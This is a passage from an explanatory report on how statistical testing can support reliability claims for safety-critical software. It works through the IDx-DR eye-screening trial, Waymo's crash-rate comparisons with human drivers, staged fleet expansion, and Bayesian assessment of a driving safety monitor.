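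The usual reply, which Zhao also gives, is that the randomness lies in the demands. Butler and Finelli accepted this, though they argued that the required numbers were out of reach. In their account, a program is either correct or incorrect, but its environment sends it a random sequence of inputs, so its errors also occur at random. Littlewood and Strigini, in their 2022 letter, call the leap-year example a textbook sampling mistake, because a fair test would draw its dates from the whole period of use. For programs that carry memory from one run to the next, they point to methods they published for the European Space Agency in 1997. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that the counterexamples violate the conditions for using the model and so cannot show that it is wrong.

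The defenders are right that cases outside a model's stated conditions do not refute it, and Daniels and Tudor allow that the model might suit a simple safety interlock with no memory. Their examples still show a serious risk, because the test record in each looks perfect and the assessor cannot tell from it that a condition has failed. To rule out the counter and the calendar, the assessor needs knowledge of the software and its surroundings that the test cannot provide.

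Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on the way developers build software, as civil aviation does. Its standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for developing and verifying software, and states that meeting them does not imply a failure rate. They report that in nearly 30 years no passenger jet has been lost because software developed to this standard or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements. In the accidents where software played a part, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it did what the requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. They therefore recommend better requirements and more mathematical proof. (Tudor's company sells a proof tool, and the trial they cite in favour of such tools tested that product.)

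Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is impressive, but answer that appealing to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, and a loosely stated one. As a rough calculation, 30 years at Bishop's figure of 50 million flight hours a year would give 1.5 billion hours. If there were no losses in that time, the record would support a loss rate below about two per billion hours, at 95% confidence, for all the software on an aircraft together. This is generous, because many of those hours were flown by aircraft with older software. It is also an average over many designs, most of them cautious developments of earlier ones, and could be calculated only after the aircraft had flown. Applying it to a new aircraft would require an estimate of how often the development process succeeds.

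The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both accept that no test before service can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. They disagree about more modest targets, such as the reactor's one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini fear that, for these targets, a general distrust of statistics will leave only the assurance that the developers followed good practice.

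That assurance is weaker still for machine learning, because the aviation record comes from software with traceable requirements, which neural networks lack. Some networks also suit the statistical model better than the programs Daniels and Tudor have in mind. A frozen classifier that examines one photograph at a time has no counter to overflow and takes no date as input. If testers draw the photographs independently from the population the device will serve, the conditions for the arithmetic hold about as well as they did for the reactor.

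## An eye-disease screening device: an error rate tested in a clinical trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Early treatment can prevent blindness, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of both eyes, taken in a primary care clinic, and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist. No clinician has to check the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine.

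*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that provided the main evidence. The trial's planners hoped for a device that missed no more than about one diseased patient in seven, whereas the reactor software had to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. A few hundred patients are enough to test an error rate as high as one in seven.

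### Two failure probabilities

Each patient is one demand, and the device can fail by missing disease or by reporting disease that is not there. Doctors describe these errors with two measures:

sensitivity = 1 − (probability of failure on a diseased patient)

specificity = 1 − (probability of failure on a healthy patient)

"Healthy" here includes patients with mild retinopathy, who don't yet need a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues call sensitivity the patient safety criterion, because a missed patient may go untreated, while a false alarm leads only to an examination by a specialist. (The driving safety monitor discussed later needs a claim that covers both errors.)

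The probability of a dangerous failure on the next patient depends on how common the disease is as well as on the device's sensitivity. The device missed 25 diseased patients among the 819 in the main analysis, or 3.1% of everyone screened. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, a device that misses the same fraction of diseased patients, 0.126, would miss 0.1 × 0.126, or about 1.3% of everyone screened. Stating sensitivity and specificity separately lets each clinic do this calculation with its own disease rate, provided its diseased patients are as easy to recognise as those in the trial.

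### The trial and its intervals

Between January and July 2017, the investigators enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care clinics. Clinic staff with no experience photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. IDx, which makes the device, funded the trial. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and denied IDx access to it and to the results until the data were final.

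The oracle was a reading centre at the University of Wisconsin. Certified photographers took a second set of pictures with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and also scanned its thickness. Three expert readers graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the device's results.

Midway through the trial, the investigators began seeking out patients with high blood sugar to include enough cases of eye disease. Of the 319 patients in the analysis who joined this way, 32% had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the other 500.

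| | Patients | Correct results | Observed rate | Primary estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased (sensitivity) | 198 | 173 | 87.4% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Healthy (specificity) | 621 | 556 | 89.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

The primary estimates come from a statistical model, which for specificity also corrects for the extra high-risk patients. The interval for sensitivity is easy to approximate from the counts. The observed miss rate is 25/198, or 0.126, and its standard error is:

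√(0.126 × 0.874 / 198) ≈ 0.024

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate puts the miss rate between about 8% and 17%. An exact binomial calculation gives 8.3% to 18.1%, or a sensitivity of 81.9% to 91.7%, which is close to the published interval.

The 621 healthy patients do not appear in this calculation, and enrolling thousands more would not make the estimate of the miss rate more precise. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many diseased patients. If the observed miss rate had stayed the same, the trial would have needed roughly 850 diseased patients to show that the true miss rate was below 15%. At the 19% prevalence among patients who joined in the ordinary way, finding that many would mean screening more than 4,000 people.

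### The pass mark

The investigators set the criteria for success in advance. They had to reject two hypotheses, that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%, each with a one-sided error probability of 2.5%. This meant that the lower end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval had to be above 75% for sensitivity and above 77.5% for specificity. Both lower ends were well above these thresholds.

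The paper also gives higher "superiority endpoints" of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The investigators used these as the alternative hypotheses when working out how many patients to enrol. They calculated that 149 diseased and 682 healthy patients would give at least an 85% chance of success if the device performed at that level. The abstract reports that the device exceeded all these endpoints. For specificity, even the lower bound was above 82.5%, but for sensitivity only the point estimate was above 85%, and the lower bound was 81.8%.

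The difference is considerable when counted in missed patients. The table shows the results of an ordinary binomial test on the 198 diseased patients, 25 of whom the device missed.

| Requirement for sensitivity | Most misses allowed |
|---|---|
| Lower bound above 75% (the trial's criterion) | 37 |
| Point estimate above 85% | 29 |
| Lower bound above 85% | 19 |

So the trial is good evidence that the device misses fewer than 25% of diseased patients, but it did not establish that the device misses fewer than 15%.

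A much smaller trial could have ruled out a 25% miss rate if it had allowed no misses. Under the zero-failure rule, detecting the disease in all of 13 diseased patients would be enough at this confidence level, but a device with a sensitivity of 85% would pass that test only about 12% of the time.

Whether 75% is a sensible minimum is a medical judgement. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard. The device compares well with those results, but the doctors examined different patients.

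### What the 95% leaves out

The intervals don't cover differences between the trial and ordinary use, and there were several.

The investigators sought out patients with high blood sugar, which changed the operational profile. If these patients had more advanced disease, which is easier to see, the device's sensitivity could be lower in an ordinary clinic than in the trial. The investigators planned to correct the specificity estimate but not the sensitivity estimate. They found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity, which is reassuring, but 25 misses are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

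The misses were also concentrated among less advanced cases. The device flagged every patient at level 43 or above on the readers' severity scale, where more than mild disease starts at level 35. These included all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. But by the zero-failure rule, having no misses in 16 patients shows only that the miss rate for that form is below about 17%, with 95% confidence.

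The FDA accepted the risk of missed disease partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings offer more chances to find it. Its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, also describes a study in which three operators with two cameras repeated the imaging procedure ten times on each of 24 patients. The device gave the same result every time for 23 of them. A second test soon after a miss would therefore probably miss the disease again, so repeat screening helps mainly if the disease has become easier to see by the next visit.

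The device rejected the images of 33 of the 852 patients whom the reading centre could grade, so they got no result. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting all ten as misses lowers the sensitivity to 173/208, or 83%, with a lower bound of about 77%. Fewer of them should be missed in ordinary use, because the instructions are to retest or refer any patient without a result. A missing result is also much safer than a false all-clear because the doctor can see that the device has failed.

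Another 40 patients had no complete grading from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues tried a worst case in which the device was wrong about all 40, and got a sensitivity of 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. The interval is surprisingly narrow. A sensitivity of 80.7% with 173 detections implies about 214 diseased patients, and an exact binomial calculation for those numbers gives a lower bound of about 75%, the figure the trial had to exclude.

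Nearly half of the 73 patients missing from the main analysis had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of those analysed. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but 47% of the missing patients were Black, compared with 28% of those analysed.

The result also applies to only one camera, the Topcon NW400, and the FDA authorised the device for use only with that camera. When the company moved to a handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye with less contrast and a smaller field of view, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that study.

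New versions of the software have needed less evidence. According to Innolitics, the manufacturer supplied no new clinical data for a 2021 update and referred to the original trial instead. For the next version, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports a new test on data from the 2018 trial, with a sensitivity of 87.7% (82.2% to 92.0%). Running two versions on the same images is a good way to check whether an update has made the device worse, but it provides no evidence about new patients. Each reuse also weakens the test, because developers who know how earlier versions scored can favour changes that suit those images.

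### Devices in routine use

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show how the number of diseased patients limits what routine data can establish. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports on 1,051 consecutive patients whom clinicians screened with a different program, DAIRET, between April and December 2025. The program flagged all 25 patients with retinopathy serious enough for referral, but because there were so few, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 86.3% to 100%. None of the 25 had severe disease, and 15 patients whom the program had cleared lacked full verification.

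*Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, a pilot study of the EyeArt program in Oslo, found a sensitivity of 89.7% for referable disease in 128 people. The reported percentages correspond to 26 of 29 diseased eyes. If every eye counted as an independent trial, the interval would run from about 73% to 98%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because a person's two eyes tend to have similar disease.

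*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports less favourable results from Moga, India. Sensitivity was 78.9% for referable retinopathy and only 26.5% for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can threaten sight. The program also accepted about 92% of the images that human graders considered unusable, so it may be giving results for images it should reject.

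Results also depend on the oracle. A 2025 review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, describes a test of IDx-DR on images from a Dutch diabetes care programme. The device's sensitivity for referable disease was 91% when specialists graded the images by one set of criteria and 68% when they graded the same images by another. This gap is more than twice the width of the published interval from the 2018 trial, and testing more patients would not remove it.

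Developers can also run further controlled trials. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three such trials of a competing device, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes the device. Such trials can include more patients with the disease. However, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, point to missing and poor-quality images as a problem outside controlled settings.

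### What regulators and ISO ask for

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it set binding conditions for later devices of the same type. Developers must give a confidence interval for every performance measure and may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification. They must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled medical devices in general. It recommends that developers set their performance goals and analysis plan before the study and compare a confidence limit with the goal. Conclusions from point estimates alone are "not generally acceptable in the primary analysis". By that standard, the 2018 trial supports the 75% figure for sensitivity but not the 85% figure.

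The FDA also warns that a device can appear more accurate than it is by rejecting difficult images as poor quality. It suggests a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected image as a failure, like the calculation above that gave 83%. It recommends that developers report results by patient group, site and camera, explain any difference between the version they tested and the one they release, and consider a plan for monitoring performance after launch. These recommendations are not binding, and the guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

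ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 is a technical specification from June 2026. ISO (2026) describes it as guidance on applying ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, to devices that use machine learning. It excludes large language models and generative AI. Its introduction, which Certifico's *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026) reprints, advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria at the start of development, since test results could otherwise influence the choice. These criteria are separate from those for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so a device can meet its sensitivity target and still be too dangerous for a particular use.

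According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, the specification mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift (a gradual change in performance) but develops neither. Manufacturers have to look elsewhere for methods of setting them.

ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The August 2025 final draft of the specification, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Medical devices*, acknowledges that nobody can estimate the probability of some machine learning risks, and it advises manufacturers to judge those risks by severity alone. This rule is cautious because manufacturers who follow it treat a serious harm as a serious risk, however rare they believe the harm to be. The trial estimated how often the device misses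 retinopathy, but a manufacturer also needs to know how often a missed case leads to loss of sight, which the trial did not measure.

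## Driverless cars: claims per mile travelled

Assessors usually divide the number of harmful events by the distance driven, because a driverless car operates continuously and a crash usually follows from many decisions over several seconds. Zhao notes that they can also count events per hour, per trip or per traffic scenario, but that these measures are not interchangeable. For example, a car in a crowded city centre covers few miles in an hour but may meet a hazard in each mile.

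### The zero-failure rule in miles

The zero-failure rule for hours of operation also applies to miles. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harmful events is below λ per mile, a fleet must drive about 3/λ miles without a harmful event. If events occur, the 3 is replaced by 4.74 for one event, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events in a given distance if they occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile.

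The rate can vary from mile to mile. If night-time miles are more dangerous than daytime ones, the total is still Poisson, and λ is the average rate for that mix of driving. Independence is the more doubtful assumption. All the cars in a fleet may run the same software, so one bad update could cause a cluster of crashes within days. An interval calculated as if those crashes were unrelated would be too narrow.

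### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

2.996 / (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

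A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

Stronger claims take much longer. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures for three human benchmarks.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
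|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is accurate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, when it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the standard error of a count, which is roughly the square root of the count. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would be expected in 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet of 100 would take 400 years to drive.

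For the third row, the formula is:

m = λ_car × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_human − λ_car))²

The 1.645 gives 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Without the 0.842, the required distance is about 5 billion miles, but the test would miss a real improvement half the time. The difference between the two rates appears squared in the denominator, so the required distance rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

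Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. At the time, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. The arithmetic still holds, but companies have since accumulated the miles by carrying paying passengers. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, added about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, more than twice what the hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would cover in a year.

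### Waymo's record to June 2026

On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals calculated from the counts, assuming the human rate is known.

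| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
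| Injury, front-to-rear collision | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Airbag deployed, head-on collision | 9 | 13 | 31% | 31% increase to 68% reduction |

The data clearly support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and also support it for most common types of crash. For head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, however, the interval includes zero difference. The intersection result also shows how more miles narrow the interval. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found the same 96% reduction over 56.7 million miles, but with an interval from 87% to 99%.

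Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this figure includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes one from June 2026, when a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

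Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. This is strong evidence in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance. The evidence is weaker in Atlanta, because human drivers would have had only about 1.9, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as them would have none about 15% of the time.

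The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads involving vehicles with their automation engaged, and judged that police would probably have recorded 22% of them. Of the crashes in that 22%, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

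With 64 crashes, the interval for the 68% reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. The decision about which crashes police would have recorded is an oracle and may be wrong, but even if the researchers had missed half of Waymo's recordable crashes, the reduction would still be 37%. The reduction also varied between cities. It was 76% in Phoenix, while the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

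IIHS also found 50 recordable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox vehicles and 10 involving other companies' vehicles. It had mileage only for Waymo, so it could not calculate the crash rates needed to judge these companies' safety records.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result, and the calculation supports this. The three crashes in the category "serious injury or worse" could include fatal ones, so the table is consistent with zero to three deaths.

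| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing parity with the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars' true death rate were 80% below the human rate, they would have only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Such a fleet would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allowed up to two deaths in 578 million miles. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance in about a year and a half, so showing a large improvement in deaths may soon be possible. Estimating such a low rate to within 20% would still require data on 96 deaths, or about 44 billion miles of driving.

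The sharp fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, but this inference relies on serious crashes being about as likely to kill someone with Waymo as with human drivers. A car could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that is unusually deadly. In Waymo's own simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence that the software can avoid human mistakes, but they provide little evidence about new mistakes that only a computer would make.

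With so few events, the counting rule can change the result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August 2026, when a car knocked a man into a Waymo car in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparison does not include this death, because Dallas is not one of its five areas and the crash happened after June. A rule that ignores fault would count a similar death within the comparison, and that one event would raise the upper bound from 1.10 to 1.75.

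### What the intervals omit

The intervals cover only the chance variation in Waymo's crash counts. Several choices made in constructing the human benchmark can change the result by more than the width of an interval.

The first is the correction for unreported crashes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo must report all of its own, so it adjusts the human injury rate upward by dividing it by 0.68. Without this correction, the expected number of human crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some correction is clearly right, but the true rate of underreporting in these cities is uncertain, and 74% lies outside the interval of 79% to 85%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably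 understates its advantage there.

The count of serious injuries has a different problem. Waymo's count includes a crash only if the company's initial report to NHTSA lists it as serious or fatal and a police report confirms this. If Waymo cannot get the police report in time, it marks the crash "unknown". A crash involving a human driver needs only the police report to be counted. The general conclusion is still secure, because Waymo could have had about 40 such crashes and remained significantly below the expected 58, but the 95% figure is less certain.

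Crash rates also depend on where cars drive. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, down to small areas within each city. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven only limited distances. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results do not carry over to country roads or snow.

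A mistake about units can be as large as any of these effects. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts one crash for each of its cars involved, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make it look much worse than it is. The figure of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock use instead counts people killed, on all kinds of roads.

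Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing the average driver reduces crashes, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs a different one. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing that share of deaths while leaving the miles unchanged would lower the human rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. The distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show they match it would rise from 275 million to about 466 million miles.

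Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Benchmarks also change over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that matches today's drivers may not match drivers ten years from now. Waymo (2025) calls its data a "living dataset" and revises the methods as research develops. Between the releases covering March and June 2026, its human benchmark for injury crashes fell from 3.91 to 3.77 per million miles, while the reported reduction stayed at 82%.

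### Dangerous mistakes without a crash

A crash rate differs from the software's failure rate. The car at the red light in Scottsdale appears to have done nothing wrong, and some dangerous mistakes cause no crash. In Atlanta and Austin, for example, Waymo cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so these incidents do not appear in the crash statistics.

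Waymo said that it had fully deployed a software fix by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025. For a hazard like this, the right measure is failures per encounter, not per mile. Each encounter with a stopped school bus is a demand, and an assessor could estimate the probability of failure on demand (pfd) if someone recorded how many stopped buses the cars had met as well as how many they had passed illegally.

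### Carrying evidence to a new version

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software, so they describe an average of past versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown. Waymo defends this on the grounds that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. The size of that loss can be calculated by subtracting the totals in Waymo's previous release, which covered 220.6 million miles to March 2026, from the current ones. Assuming that Waymo didn't revise the earlier counts, this leaves about 27 injury crashes in the following 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 in the earlier miles.

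The software may have improved, but the interval for 27 crashes runs from 0.35 to 0.77, so the change could be due to chance. One quarter's driving is enough to show that the fleet still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but far too little to support a claim about deaths. A new version of the software starts with no miles.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on using safe operation before a software change to support a claim about the software after it. To do this, the assessor needs some justified belief that the change was an improvement.

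If an assessor is 95% sure that the old version's death rate is below some limit, and 98% sure that the new version is no worse, they can be at least 93% sure that the new version is below the limit. After five such updates, this minimum falls to 85%. Miles driven by older versions therefore support a weaker claim with each update unless new miles are added. The school bus inquiry suggests that 98% may be too high even for an update made solely to fix a known fault.

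### Expanding in stages

A company can limit the harm from a bad version by starting with a small fleet and adding cars as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad report that Bishop and colleagues have given this practice a mathematical form called "confidence bootstrapping". At each stage, the assessor calculates a conservative lower bound on the probability of operating without failure over a limited future period. That bound determines how far the fleet may expand, and safe operation during one stage raises the bound for the next.

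The rule for an assessor with no useful prior belief, which gave even odds of doubling a failure-free record, shows roughly how this works. After t miles without a serious event, the probability of none in the next s miles is t/(t + s). If the company wants this probability to be at least 90%, the next stage can be up to one-ninth of the distance driven so far. A fleet that has driven 9 million miles without a serious event may drive 1 million more before the next review, and then about 1.1 million. It takes seven stages to double the total.

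Staging lets the company stop after a serious event, before a much larger fleet has repeated the mistake. It does not make any single mile safer, and the chance of getting through all seven stages without an event is still only about 48%. The simple rule also does not allow a new car to start, because t is zero. Bishop and colleagues get round this with conservative Bayesian inference, which lets the assessor begin from evidence other than road miles.

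Waymo also expands in stages. In July 2026 it announced that driverless cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would at first carry only its employees, and that its new Hyundai model would begin with a specialist on board. In Houston it opened the service to people on a waiting list in February and to everyone in August. Waymo does not tie the stages to a mileage or confidence level in these announcements, although it says it reviews each release against acceptance criteria before deployment.

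NHTSA's Standing General Order, the US federal rule behind the crash data, requires companies to report crashes but sets no maximum crash rate. The industry's standards set no maximum either. Under ISO 26262, for example, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development work must be, but not how many crashes per million miles are acceptable.

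## A driving safety monitor: combining test results with earlier evidence

A driverless car's main software repeatedly proposes what to do next, such as a speed and a path for the coming seconds. In some designs, a separate safety monitor checks each proposal and either allows it or hands control to a fallback system. Salako and Muhammad use such a monitor as their example. It is a binary classifier, and each proposal it checks is one demand.

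The monitor can fail by missing a dangerous proposal or by raising a false alarm about a safe one. A false alarm counts as a failure because needless emergency braking in traffic can also cause a crash. If P is the probability of a false alarm on the next demand and Q is the probability of a miss, the monitor's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is P + Q.

That sum can make a useless monitor look good. If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, a monitor that allows everything would miss every dangerous proposal and still have a pfd of one in 100,000. An assessor also needs a claim about the monitor's performance on dangerous proposals alone, just as the eye-screening trial needed a separate figure for diseased patients. Salako and Muhammad use the sum and leave sensitivity and specificity as an extension.

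The oracle is harder to build for interventions than for allowed proposals. When the monitor allows a proposal, later sensor records usually show whether it was safe. When the monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation. Salako and Muhammad illustrate this with an invented log. In it, the monitor overrides a car that is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second, and the reconstruction shows that the intervention was a false alarm. Two demands later, at 20.9 metres, the monitor allows a proposal that it should have stopped.

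They also imagine a full log of 50,000 demands in one narrow set of conditions, such as dry daytime driving at city junctions, with two false alarms and two misses. These four failures alone support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the pfd is below about one in 5,500. An assessor who wants to make a stronger claim needs more tests or other evidence.

### Starting beliefs and test results

Before a monitor goes on the road, its developers usually know something about it from simulations, design checks and experience with similar products. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor gives each possible probability of failure on demand (pfd) a prior probability, then multiplies it by the probability that a monitor with that pfd would have produced the test results. The assessor then rescales these products to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities.

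Suppose an assessor thinks the pfd is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100, and the monitor then handles 100 demands without failing. The probability of that result is about 90% if the pfd is one in 1,000 and about 37% if it is one in 100. The posterior probability of the lower pfd is therefore 0.905/(0.905 + 0.366), or about 71%.

A real pfd can take any value between 0 and 1, so a complete prior has to assign a probability to every range of values. Assessors rarely have evidence that detailed, so they often choose a mathematically convenient curve. The uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the monitor fails on more than half of its demands, and only a 1 in 10,000 chance that its pfd is below 1 in 10,000, so it is less neutral than it looks. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more probability near 0 and 1, which raises the chance of a pfd below 1 in 10,000 to about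 64 in 10,000.

The choice of prior affects how much testing a claim needs. For 95% confidence in a pfd below one in 10,000, the uniform prior requires about 29,960 failure-free demands, almost exactly the same as the zero-failure rule. The Jeffreys prior requires only about 19,200. The difference of more than 10,000 demands comes entirely from the shape of the prior, which is not based on evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that such assumptions do little harm when the data outweigh the prior, but strongly affect the conclusion when the tests produce few or no failures.

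### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most one in 100,000", instead of choosing a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the safety claim.

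The approach grew partly out of the licensing of Sizewell B. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the primary protection software was originally required to have a pfd of one in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The safety case used one in 1,000 instead, and some people reasoned that this weaker figure was cautious enough to treat as certain. The paper examines when such reasoning is valid. Zhao, Robu and colleagues later proved the version that applies here, which also allows for failures during testing, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

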